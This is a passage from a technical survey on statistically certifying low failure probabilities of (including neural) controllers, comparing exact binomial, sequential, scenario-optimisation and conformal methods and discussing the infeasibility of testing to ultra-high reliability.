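For plain failure counts, there is no good reason to use anything but the exact bound. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, and *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that it also always lies inside the interval from another method in the verification literature. In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), Nazeri, Badings and colleagues also got tighter intervals from the exact bound than from the scenario approach, which two of them had used earlier for the same task.

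Testers probably still use Hoeffding's inequality because it does little harm when failures are common. Budde and colleagues give the example of estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs, while the exact method requires 9,701 in its worst case, where the probability is near one half. That factor of two grows to half a million at p = 10⁻⁶, which someone used to the smaller factor could easily miss.

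Yu and colleagues' experiment lies between these extremes. They trained a network to imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, and counted a run as a failure if the network's output strayed more than 0.00026 from the controller's at any point. About 9.0% of 100,000 runs failed. At δ = 10⁻⁵, Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 9.8% and empirical Bernstein gave 9.5%, while the exact bound would have been about 9.4%. With only 1,000 runs, the empirical Bernstein bound was barely tighter than Hoeffding's (15.8% against 16.4%), because its last term is large when N is small.

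In this case the definition of failure mattered far more than the choice of bound. Yu and colleagues later ran the controller from 500,000 random starting states, and it never violated a constraint. They present this as supporting evidence and as a sign that their guarantee is conservative, but it is also a zero-failure test. At the same δ, the upper bound on the probability of a constraint violation is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 4,000 times lower than the 9.5% they certified through the network's accuracy.

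The looser bounds are useful when outcomes aren't just 0 or 1, as with energy use, rewards or the weighted samples of importance sampling, but their guarantees can be weak. GS and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality to a simulated robot's reward, which averaged about 22 over 10,000 episodes, and could guarantee only that the true mean was above −278. The margin is proportional to the range of possible rewards, and a margin of 300 implies that they allowed for a range of 20,000.

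### The chance of rejecting a good controller

δ limits the chance that a bad controller passes the test, which protects the public. The manufacturer also worries that a good controller will fail it by bad luck.

In a zero-failure test, a controller passes with probability (1 − p)^N. Putting in N = ln(1/δ)/ε turns this into approximately

δ^(p/ε).

Suppose a controller's true failure probability p is ε/10, ten times better than required. At 95% confidence, the test rejects it with probability 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. If p is ε/2, the test rejects it 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a controller has to be about 58 times better than required, which for ε = 10⁻⁶ means p ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Higher confidence increases the rejection rate. At 99.9% confidence, the test rejects a controller with p = ε/10 about half the time.

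The remedy is to allow some failures and run more episodes. A guide to reliability testing from the standards body ASTM describes such fixed plans: the test succeeds if no more than a set number of the units fail. Its shorthand for the claim is a pair of numbers, so that R99C90 means 99% reliability with 90% confidence. The target for VerticalCAS would be R99.9999C95. Several plans meet it, and they treat good controllers very differently:

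| Failures allowed | Episodes for ε = 10⁻⁶ | Rejected if p = ε/10 | Rejected if p = ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 3% | 61% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 0.1% | 43% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | under 0.001% | 23% |

All five plans pass an unacceptable controller at most 5% of the time. If the manufacturer believes that p is around ε/10, roughly doubling the test from 3.0 to 6.3 million episodes is probably worthwhile. If p is ε/2, a controller has a 95% chance of passing only if the test runs about 31 million episodes and allows up to 22 failures. Improving the controller may be cheaper than running a test that long.

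Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, build this calculation into controller design and demonstrate the controller on a vertical farm. Their method has a setting that trades performance against caution. It calculates the largest number of violations that would still pass the test, then adjusts the setting to aim for a violation rate somewhat below that limit, because aiming exactly at the limit would often lead to rejection by chance alone.

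If a candidate fails, the method changes the setting and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. Each attempt uses new test scenarios and an equal share of δ, because an unacceptable controller could pass by chance on any attempt. With δ = 0.05 for each attempt, 14 unacceptable candidates in a row would have a better than even chance of including one that passes. Sharing δ among ten attempts lowers it to 0.005 for each. For a target of 10⁻⁶, this raises the number of failure-free episodes needed from 3.0 to 5.3 million, which is less than double.

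### Why a tester can't just run more episodes

Suppose a test plan requires 3.0 million episodes with no failures, and one episode fails. Running another 1.7 million and issuing the certificate if none of them fails would not be valid, even though the table above lists 4.7 million episodes with one failure as enough.

Extending a failed test isn't valid, because the exact bound assumes that the tester fixed N without looking at the results. The extension gives a second chance only to controllers that failed the first test. If p is just above the target, 5% of controllers pass at 3.0 million episodes and another 2.6% pass after the extension, so the real error rate is 7.6%.

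GS and colleagues recommend something close to this. They suggest that, instead of running a large fixed number such as 10,000 episodes, a tester can proceed "adaptively" and take more samples only when early results look promising. Suppose someone follows that advice with their own counts, for a target of 0.05 at 90% confidence. The tester runs 45 episodes and passes the controller if none fails. Otherwise the test continues to 77 episodes, allowing one failure in total, then to 105 with two and to 132 with three. For a controller just above the target, the chance of having passed grows as follows:

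| Checked after | Failures allowed so far | Chance of having passed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 episodes | 0 | 9.9% |
| 77 episodes | 1 | 14.5% |
| 105 episodes | 2 | 17.6% |
| 132 episodes | 3 | 19.9% |

After four checks, the error rate is twice the stated 10%. It keeps growing with further checks. With no limit on the number of episodes, a controller exactly on the target would eventually pass with certainty, because the observed rate keeps fluctuating and sooner or later dips low enough. (The 10,000-episode results in *CORE-RL* don't have this problem, since the number was fixed.)

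Budde and colleagues describe a related mistake in simulation tools. The user specifies how narrow the confidence interval should be, and the software recalculates the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. They show that this stopping rule makes even the exact binomial interval cover the true value less often than it should. Of ten tools that let the user set the precision this way, only two used a sound method by default.

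The tester can always stop a zero-failure test at the first failure, since the controller can no longer pass. Bad controllers therefore take relatively few episodes to reject. If p is 10⁻⁴, the first failure comes after 10,000 episodes on average, and the remaining 2.99 million planned episodes are unnecessary.

The tester can also plan the extension in advance and divide δ between the checks. With 0.025 for each, the controller passes if it has no failures in 3.7 million episodes. If it has exactly one, the test continues to 5.6 million episodes, and the controller passes if it has no further failures. A controller with p = ε/10 passes this test about 90% of the time and needs 4.2 million episodes on average. Under the fixed plan that allows one failure, it passes 92% of the time but needs 4.7 million episodes.

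Yu and colleagues instead enlarge the sample until the bound looks good enough, then draw a completely new sample for the deciding test. The earlier checks don't invalidate the final bound, because it uses only the new sample. But if the deciding test fails, their procedure starts again. Each restart adds another chance of a false pass, so the overall error rate grows unless the tester divides δ among the attempts.

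### Tests that can stop at any time

Some tests allow a check after every single episode. The idea is easiest to follow as a bet. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets on each episode being safe, at these odds:

1. After a safe episode, the money grows by a factor of (1 − ε/10) ÷ (1 − ε), or about 1 + 0.9ε.
2. After a failure, the tester loses nine-tenths of it.

If p equals ε, the average factor is ε × 0.1 + (1 − ε) × (1 − ε/10) ÷ (1 − ε) = 1, so the bet is fair. If p is above ε, the tester loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, if a player starts a fair or unfavourable game with 1 unit of money and can never go below zero, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The tester can therefore check the money after every episode and pass the controller as soon as the total reaches 20. The probability of passing a controller whose p is ε or higher is then at most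 5%.

Taking logarithms shows what this costs. After k failures, the money reaches 20 when

N ≈ (ln 20 + k ln 10) ÷ 0.9ε.

For ε = 10⁻⁶, this plan requires 3.3 million episodes if none fail, and each failure adds 2.6 million. With one failure, the total is 5.9 million, compared with 4.7 million for a fixed plan that allows one failure, but the tester doesn't need to decide in advance how many failures to allow. A controller with p = ε/10 always passes eventually, after an average of 4.5 million episodes. A fixed plan that allows two failures takes 6.3 million and rejects the same controller 3% of the time.

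This is one half of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's full test also has a lower limit at which the tester stops and rejects the claim. Budde and colleagues recommend the test as an efficient way to compare a probability with a threshold, provided the user accepts an indifference region, which is a range of values around the threshold where either answer is acceptable. In the bet above, the region runs from ε/10 to ε.

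The best size of bet depends on p. If p is ε/2, the money grows about sixfold over an average gap between failures, but each failure cuts it to a tenth. The money therefore shrinks in the long run, and the controller passes only about half the time, however long the test runs. A smaller bet, which loses only half the money at each failure, guarantees that this controller eventually passes, after about 20 million episodes on average. But a failure-free test then takes 6.0 million episodes instead of 3.3 million.

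More advanced versions adjust the bets as results come in. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses one to test controllers as they move from simulation to a real machine. The guarantee holds for any betting strategy and any stopping rule, as long as each bet depends only on earlier outcomes. As in any other test, the controller has to stay fixed throughout.

The tester can also use the bets to calculate a confidence sequence, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability for every N. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these bounds are correct at once, so the tester can stop whenever the bound falls below the target.

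*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to test many candidate safety margins against the same stream of data. The chance of certifying even one margin wrongly stays at δ, rather than the Mδ obtained by adding up the error rates for M candidates, because evidence that a small margin is sufficient is also evidence for every larger one.

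Ray and Thakkar estimate that allowing a test to stop at any time raises the required number of episodes by only a small factor and doesn't change how that number depends on ε. It can't lower the minimum either. Under any stopping rule, a test that passes a controller after N failure-free episodes will pass one whose failure probability p is just above ε with a probability of at least about (1 − ε)^N. To keep that error rate to 5% when ε is 10⁻⁶, any test that relies only on counting failures needs an N of at least 3.0 million.

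## When the certificate is fitted to the same samples

Suppose an engineer runs VerticalCAS through 3.0 million encounters and finds 30 near mid-air collisions. The engineer adds a patch that gives the right advisory in exactly those 30 encounters and changes nothing in any others. A rerun of the same 3.0 million encounters has no failures, so the zero-failure rule seems to certify a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, but the real probability is still about 10⁻⁵.

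The zero-failure rule assumes that the finished controller had probability p of failing in each test episode. But it could not fail in the 30 encounters that mattered, because the engineer wrote the patch to handle them. In practice nobody would write such a patch by hand, but a large network trained on the test episodes can learn to do much the same thing.

The simplest remedy is held-out testing, in which the engineer finishes the controller and then tests it on new episodes that had no influence on it. The count of 3.0 million then holds however the engineer arrived at the design. But new episodes are sometimes scarce, and the engineer may want to use all the data for the design. The engineer can instead reuse the design samples for the certificate, but this requires extra episodes, and their number depends on how freely the design could adapt to the samples.

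### Choosing from a list

The mildest kind of fitting is to run M finished controllers through the same N episodes and keep the best. As with repeated attempts at a test, the tester gives each controller an equal share of δ, here δ/M. With no failures allowed, this gives the finite-family bound:

N ≈ (ln(1/δ) + ln M) ÷ ε.

For ε = 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, certification takes 9.9 million episodes for a list of 1,000 controllers and 16.8 million for a list of a million.

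Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, applied the bound to a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay at least 100 metres up but performs best close to that limit. Karg and colleagues trained four networks to imitate a slower controller, with height buffers of 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres, and tested all four on the same 1,388 one-minute flights. With that many flights, a network passes at ε = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁶ if it fails at most three times. The 1,388 comes from a simplified formula, and the exact sum requires only about 1,140. The networks failed 728, 8, 3 and 1 times respectively, so those with buffers of 4 and 6 metres passed. Because the bound covers all four networks at once, the researchers could choose the 4-metre one for its stronger pull.

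The ln M term applies to the number of random draws, not to the computing time. Each controller still has to fly every episode unless it fails one first, so a list of 1,000 controllers could take up to 9.9 billion simulations.

The tester also has to fix the list before drawing the episodes. If the network was trained on the test episodes, the list must include every network that the training could have produced. With 1,000 weights stored in 32 bits each, that is 2³²⁰⁰⁰ networks. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22,000, so certifying the claim takes 22 billion failure-free episodes, over 7,000 times as many as a held-out test.

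### Fitting a few numbers

Counting every possible design gives a loose bound. The **scenario approach** gives a much tighter one when the fit is a convex optimization problem with few adjustable parameters.

Suppose a neural controller lands a drone, and an engineer wants a circle on the ground that will contain nearly every landing. The engineer simulates N landings and draws the smallest circle around all of them. This fits three numbers, two for the centre and one for the radius. The circle contains all N landings by construction, so finding no failures among them doesn't support the same bound on the failure probability as it would for a circle drawn beforehand.

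In general, a scenario program picks d numbers, written z, to minimise a cost while satisfying one constraint for each sampled episode wᵢ:

minimise c·z, subject to g(z, wᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The constraints must be convex in z, which means that any blend of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. The samples must be independent, and the program must have a single solution (a tie-break rule will do). Let V be the probability that a new episode violates the fitted solution. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that

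P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The tester needs an N large enough to bring the right side down to δ. The right side is the same sum as in the exact binomial bound, with d − 1 in place of the number of failures, so fitting d numbers takes as many episodes as allowing d − 1 failures in a test of a fixed controller.

Many papers use a simpler condition that is always sufficient:

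N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the two give these counts:

| Numbers fitted (d) | Exact condition | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed design, fresh episodes) | 3.0 million | – |
| 1 | 3.0 million | 8.0 million |
| 10 | 15.7 million | 26 million |
| 100 | 117 million | 206 million |
| 1,000 | 1.05 billion | 2.0 billion |

Fitting a single number requires no extra samples under the exact condition. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2024) relies on this case in a tool for testing networks with random inputs. The tool fits one number, the distance by which a target region must grow or shrink to contain every sampled output. Its formula replaces the factor 2 with e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. To claim 99.9% containment at 99.9% confidence, it requires 12,510 samples, while the exact condition requires 6,905. The tool also offers an inequality related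 to Hoeffding's, which requires 3,800,452 samples for an error of 0.001.

As the number of fitted parameters d grows, the exact count approaches d/ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a network with a million weights would need about 10¹² episodes. Even then, the theorem wouldn't apply, because a network's output is not convex in all its weights.

### Support constraints

The number d enters through the samples that determine the solution. In the landing example, two or three landings on the edge of the circle determine it, and removing any other landing leaves it unchanged. A sample whose removal changes the solution is a **support constraint**, and a convex program with d variables has at most d of them.

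A short argument turns this into a probability:

1. Draw one more landing, making N + 1 in total, and fit the circle to all of them.
2. The new landing can fall outside the old circle only if it is a support constraint of the new one.
3. At most three of the N + 1 landings are support constraints, and each landing is equally likely to be the last one drawn.
4. The new landing therefore falls outside the old circle with probability at most 3/(N + 1), averaged over all the samples that the engineer might have drawn.

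For d fitted numbers, the average is at most d/(N + 1). The binomial sum gives a stronger result for a tester who wants confidence in one particular fit. It is exact when the program always has d support constraints, so no tighter bound exists for such programs.

If the program has fewer than d support constraints, d overstates the number of samples needed. *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs with Structured Dependence* (2015) proves a smaller limit on the number of support constraints for certain programs in which the random quantities have fewer dimensions than the design. A controller with hundreds of adjustable settings and only two random disturbances might then need far fewer samples than d suggests.

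A tight fit will usually fail a held-out test, even though the test needs only 3.0 million episodes in the table, compared with 15.7 million for the scenario theorem with ten fitted numbers. If ten numbers fit 15.7 million samples as closely as possible, the violation probability averages 10 in 15.7 million, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of seeing no violations in 3.0 million fresh episodes is then only about 17%, while the scenario theorem certifies the same fit with no further test. Held-out testing works best when the design has some margin, for example because the engineer enlarged the circle after fitting it.

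### Counting after the fit

The number of support constraints is often unknown until the program is solved. In 2018 Campi and Garatti published a "wait-and-judge" version of the theorem, in which the tester solves the program, counts the support constraints, and then calculates the bound from that count. Their later work does not require convexity. It replaces support constraints with a compression set, a subset of the samples from which the algorithm would produce the same result as from the full set.

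*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) uses this to train neural safety certificates. A safety certificate, or barrier function, assigns a number to every state. The number must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Along a trajectory, it must rise too slowly to get from the starting level to the unsafe level before the episode ends. Any trajectory along which the certificate meets these conditions is safe.

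Their training algorithm keeps the compression set small. It starts from fixed weights and adjusts them to suit the worst-fitting trajectory among those picked so far. When another trajectory fits even worse and would push the weights the opposite way, the algorithm picks that one too. If the final network still doesn't fit every trajectory, the algorithm discards the picked ones and starts again with the rest, but the discarded trajectories still count towards the compression set. The idea of picking samples one at a time comes from an earlier method. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) presents that method as a wrapper that works with any data-driven design method and needs no separate test data.

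For ε = 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, the formula in Rickard and colleagues gives 7.8 million trajectories if the network depends on one of them, 9.9 million if it depends on two and 23 million if it depends on ten. The number of weights doesn't matter. A convex program with ten variables needs only 15.7 million, because its user knows in advance that the solution depends on at most ten trajectories. With a neural network, the tester finds out only after training whether there were enough trajectories.

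The experiments used 1,000 trajectories and δ = 10⁻⁵. On a system with two state variables, a network with 51 parameters gave average risk bounds of 0.026 for reaching a goal, 0.052 for avoiding an unsafe region, and 0.037 for both together. On a system with eight state variables, a network with 211 parameters gave a bound of only 0.019, which corresponds to a compression set of one or two trajectories. The bound evidently depends more on how hard it is to separate safe from unsafe trajectories than on the size of the system or the network.

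These guarantees concern whole new trajectories, so they are comparable with p. However, the algorithm checks the certificate's values at starting and unsafe states only on a fixed set of points, so the guarantees also depend on someone establishing that the conditions hold between those points.

Rickard and colleagues also tested the trajectories directly, without a certificate, and got a bound of 0.018 for the systems that never failed. This is still higher than necessary because their formula divides δ by N, which a test of a fixed property doesn't require. The exact binomial bound would be 0.011.

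The gap widened sharply when about 1.1% of the trajectories were unsafe. The direct test gave a bound of 0.042, while the certificate gave 0.388. By the certificate's formula, a bound that high means a compression set of about 300 of the 1,000 trajectories. The algorithm had apparently discarded hundreds of safe trajectories along with the dozen or so unsafe ones before it found a network that fitted the rest. Training took about five hours, and the direct test took three seconds.

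So this kind of certificate is a poor way to estimate or bound p for a finished controller. Rickard and colleagues instead want it as a step towards using certificates to design controllers.

Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with an earlier one by Nejati and colleagues. The earlier method gives a stronger guarantee, that the system is safe from every starting state with the stated confidence, but it requires known limits on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between states. For a motor with two state variables, it took 257,149 samples to reach 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 samples at the same confidence, but could show only that the risk was at most 1%. The number of samples the earlier method needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and on a system with four, it gave a confidence close to zero.

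### Certificates for states and single steps

*Training with Hard Constraints* returns to the convex theorem by fitting only the last layer of a certificate network. With the earlier layers fixed, the output is linear in the last-layer weights, so the search becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with a million samples. Fitting the earlier layers too would make the problem non-convex.

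Without a refitted last layer, the pre-trained network violated a condition on at least one sample in every case. After refitting with a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, the conditions could fail on at most 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the states for an inverted pendulum, and on at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a system with ten state variables. Each system took less than two minutes.

Each sample here is a state, not an episode. The pendulum's certificate gives a 99.7% chance of reaching the goal safely, provided the conditions also hold in the small leftover region. The theorem limits how much of the state space that region covers, but not how often trajectories pass through it. A region covering 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the states could affect nearly every episode if it lies where most trajectories go. The ε in this guarantee is therefore not a failure probability per episode and isn't comparable to a target such as 10⁻⁶ per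 encounter.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, certify single steps. Their claim has two layers: for all but a share α₁ of the states in a safe set, the chance of leaving the set at the next step is at most α₂. If the certificate has m adjustable coefficients, the claim requires

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))(ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

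The product α₁α₂ appears because each sample pairs one random state with one random disturbance, and the scenario theorem limits the overall probability that such a pair violates the certificate. If more than a fraction α₁ of the states each had a violation probability above α₂, the overall probability would exceed α₁α₂. Keeping the overall probability below α₁α₂ therefore ensures that at most a fraction α₁ of the states have a violation probability above α₂.

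The experiments set α₁ and α₂ to 0.05 and δ to 10⁻⁶, which required 15,053 samples with four coefficients and 114,253 with 128. Reducing both α₁ and α₂ to 10⁻³, with four coefficients at 95% confidence, requires 16 million samples. A 10⁻⁶ claim for ten fitted numbers needs about as many, but the certificate guarantees much less about an episode. A chance of 10⁻³ per step can add up to 4% over 40 steps, and the remaining 0.1% of states have no guarantee. With α₁ and α₂ both at 10⁻⁶, the number of samples rises to 16 trillion.

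Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at every step while the system runs. They acknowledge that this doesn't make every trajectory safe. The guarantee also measures the share of bad states by volume, and a controller may steer the system into those states far more often than their volume suggests.

Sampling several disturbances for each state reduces the number of states needed. In the smallest examples, the number fell from 15,053 to 3,764, but each state needed 45 disturbances, for a total of about 169,000 simulated steps. This helps when starting states are scarce and repeating a step from the same state is easy.

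Wu and colleagues also give a bound for certificates that aren't convex in their parameters, including some neural networks. The bound depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. For an overall violation chance of 10⁻⁶ and a VC dimension of 10, the bound requires about 900 million samples, compared with 26 million under the simple scenario bound with ten variables.

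Samples are easy to reuse by accident. Two of the same researchers helped write a 2020 paper that applied the scenario theorem twice, first to starting states and then to moments in time, using the same sampled times in both. The second application therefore depended on a fit that had already used its samples. Wu and colleagues point out that this invalidates the guarantee, and they correct it by using fresh samples for the second application. They also question earlier work by Nazeri and colleagues on policy synthesis, which they think uses the full δ at several stages without dividing it.

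### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is another popular way to get guarantees for learned systems, and it may appear to need fewer episodes. The tester runs n calibration episodes with a finished controller and gives each a failure score, with higher scores meaning closer to failure. The threshold is the score at position

⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new episode is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its score exceeds the threshold with probability at most ε. This ε is the miscoverage.

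If the position is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough and the threshold is infinite. A finite threshold requires n ≥ 1/ε − 1, which is 999,999 episodes for ε = 10⁻⁶. This is about a third of the 3.0 million episodes required by the zero-failure rule.

This method needs fewer episodes because its guarantee is weaker. The miscoverage of 10⁻⁶ is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With 999,999 episodes, the threshold is the highest score seen, and about 37% of calibration sets give a threshold that new episodes exceed more often than once in a million. Reducing that share to 5% requires (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which again takes 3.0 million episodes.

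O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that the counts agree because ranking the scores amounts to solving a scenario program with one variable, the threshold, and discarding the samples above it. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the connection to more general designs that discard samples.

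The two guarantees are easy to confuse. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 trajectories of a car steered by a neural network. All of them avoided the obstacles and reached the target, so every score was zero. With ε = 0.001, the threshold is the score at position ⌈0.999 × 1,001⌉ = 1,000, which is the largest score and also zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that any future trajectory will succeed "at 99.9% confidence". But the 99.9% is the average success rate, 1 − ε, not the confidence, 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the same 1,000 trajectories show only that the car fails in at most 0.3% of episodes.

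## When the required number of episodes cannot be run

Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes at least 3.0 million failure-free episodes, and certifying 10⁻⁹ takes at least 3.0 billion. Whether a tester can run that many depends on how long each episode takes and how much it costs.

### From episodes to time and money

The time needed for a test is

time = N × L ÷ (s × m),

where N is the number of episodes, L is the length of one episode in real operation, s is the speed of the simulator relative to real time, and m is the number of runs in parallel.

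If an episode lasts one minute, slightly longer than a VerticalCAS encounter, three billion episodes amount to about 5,700 years of operation. One simulator running at 1,000 times real time would take 5.7 years to run them, and 1,000 such simulators would take about two days.

The table adds costs, assuming for illustration that an hour with a real vehicle costs $1,000 and an hour on a computer costs $1.

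| Test | Cost per episode | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real vehicles | $17 | 7 months, $50 million | 570 years, $50 billion |
| 1,000 detailed simulators in real time | 1.7 cents | 2 days, $50,000 | 5.7 years, $50 million |
| 1,000 simplified simulators at 1,000 times real time | 0.0017 cents | 3 minutes, $50 | 2 days, $50,000 |

Whether the required number of episodes can be run therefore depends on the budget and the time available. At these prices, $50 million pays for enough episodes to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with real vehicles or 10⁻⁹ in a detailed simulator. Running more simulators in parallel shortens the test without lowering its cost, while a faster simulator reduces both the time and the cost.

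If a system acts only in rare encounters, the tester can also skip the uneventful hours between them. Three million 40-second encounters last about 33,000 hours in total. At one encounter per thousand flight hours, they would occur over three billion flight hours, so testing only the encounters makes the test 90,000 times shorter. This saving isn't available for a controller that acts throughout the flight. It is the credit for rarity in another form, and it depends on the same encounter rate.

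### Butler and Finelli's life test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the best-known argument that nobody can test for such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. This limit is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and allows one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average.

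In a life test, engineers run copies of the system under operating conditions and record when they fail. With one copy, the first failure happens after 1.14 million years on average. With 100 copies, the average falls to about 11,400 years, and with 10,000 copies, to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that projects could rarely afford more than ten copies, so they ruled out life testing. They were writing about conventional software, but the calculation applies equally to a neural network because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside.

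An appendix describes a more reliable test for distinguishing a good system that averages 10¹⁰ hours between failures from a bad one that averages 10⁹. The tester waits for the third failure, which takes 342 years on average for a good system with 10,000 copies running. The test rejects a good system 5% of the time and accepts a bad one about 1% of the time.

A good system could pass in 93 years instead of 342, which is still far too long. The test accepts any system whose third failure comes after 8.2 billion hours in total, so the tester can stop at that point if there have been at most two failures.

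### Extrapolating from fixes

As engineers fix the faults that testing reveals, the failure rate falls. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that trend and extrapolates it, which engineers hope can replace some of the testing.

Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from debugging data collected in an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages of debugging. On the fitted curve, this probability falls by a factor of about four with each fix. If the system processes ten inputs per second, the requirement for the ten-hour mission becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes.

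But the engineers have to find the 23rd fault before they can fix it. According to the curve, it causes a failure once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it takes 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, the last fault takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

The saving is small because the last fault is only slightly more frequent than the target rate. Extrapolation shortens the test by roughly the same factor as a single fix lowers the program's failure rate. Compared with waiting 1.14 million years for one failure, it shortens the test by a factor of 3.4 for the first program and 25 for the best of the six. Butler and Finelli also assumed that the curve fits perfectly down to the target rate, which nobody can check without running the long test.

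Debugging tends to improve reliability more slowly as it proceeds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report test data from a military-style command and control system. Reaching an average of 289 seconds between failures took 22 times that average in testing time, and reaching 1,054 seconds took 70 times the new average. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones are harder to find and fixing them helps less. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

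A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to growth models in safety-critical work, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

That advice fits neural controllers particularly well because retraining a network on its failures can change its response to any state, whereas a programmer who corrects a line of code can often tell which other functions depend on it.

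### Accelerated testing

Butler and Finelli did identify one way to make the test feasible. If a system receives K inputs per hour and the tester needs a time R to test each one, the expected time until the first failure is

D = R × K × t ÷ P,

where P is the failure probability allowed on a mission of t hours. They held R at 0.1 seconds and varied K. The middle column of the table below converts their cases into speed relative to real time, by dividing the interval between inputs by 0.1 seconds.

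| Inputs arrive | Test speed relative to real time | Expected test time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 10 | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 600 | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 36,000 | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 864,000 | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 26 million | 16 days |

They saw little use for this in flight control, where the system needs at least ten inputs per second and the tester can't change that rate. Slower systems usually do more computing per input, so R rises as K falls. The tester also has to decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

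*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example of the last problem. A control algorithm already in service could process about a million test cases per second on one processor core, but only 320 per second when a second program checked the answers. Even so, the 4.6 million tests needed to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence would take only four hours on one core. For VerticalCAS the check is trivial, since the simulator only has to test whether the final separation is below 100 feet.

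The formula depends on R × K, so lowering R shortens the test just as much as lowering K by the same factor. A flight controller can't go an hour between inputs, but using a simulator that runs 36,000 times faster than real time shortens the test just as much.

### What failure-free operation supports

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe about a system that has never failed. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. This gives the probability that the system's failure rate is below a given limit, which a confidence level does not.

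For an observer with no initial opinion, who treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the probability that the system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, we would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

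An observer with a favourable initial opinion of the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000 hours. The observer has to start out believing that the chance is already 46% for the test to raise it to 50%.

They looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong belief and found none sufficient. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that still leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders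 of magnitude needed.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A demand is an occasion when a protection system has to act, much like an encounter for VerticalCAS. Testing to this level is feasible. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, and engineers ran such a test on the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor.

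### The hours in IEC 61508

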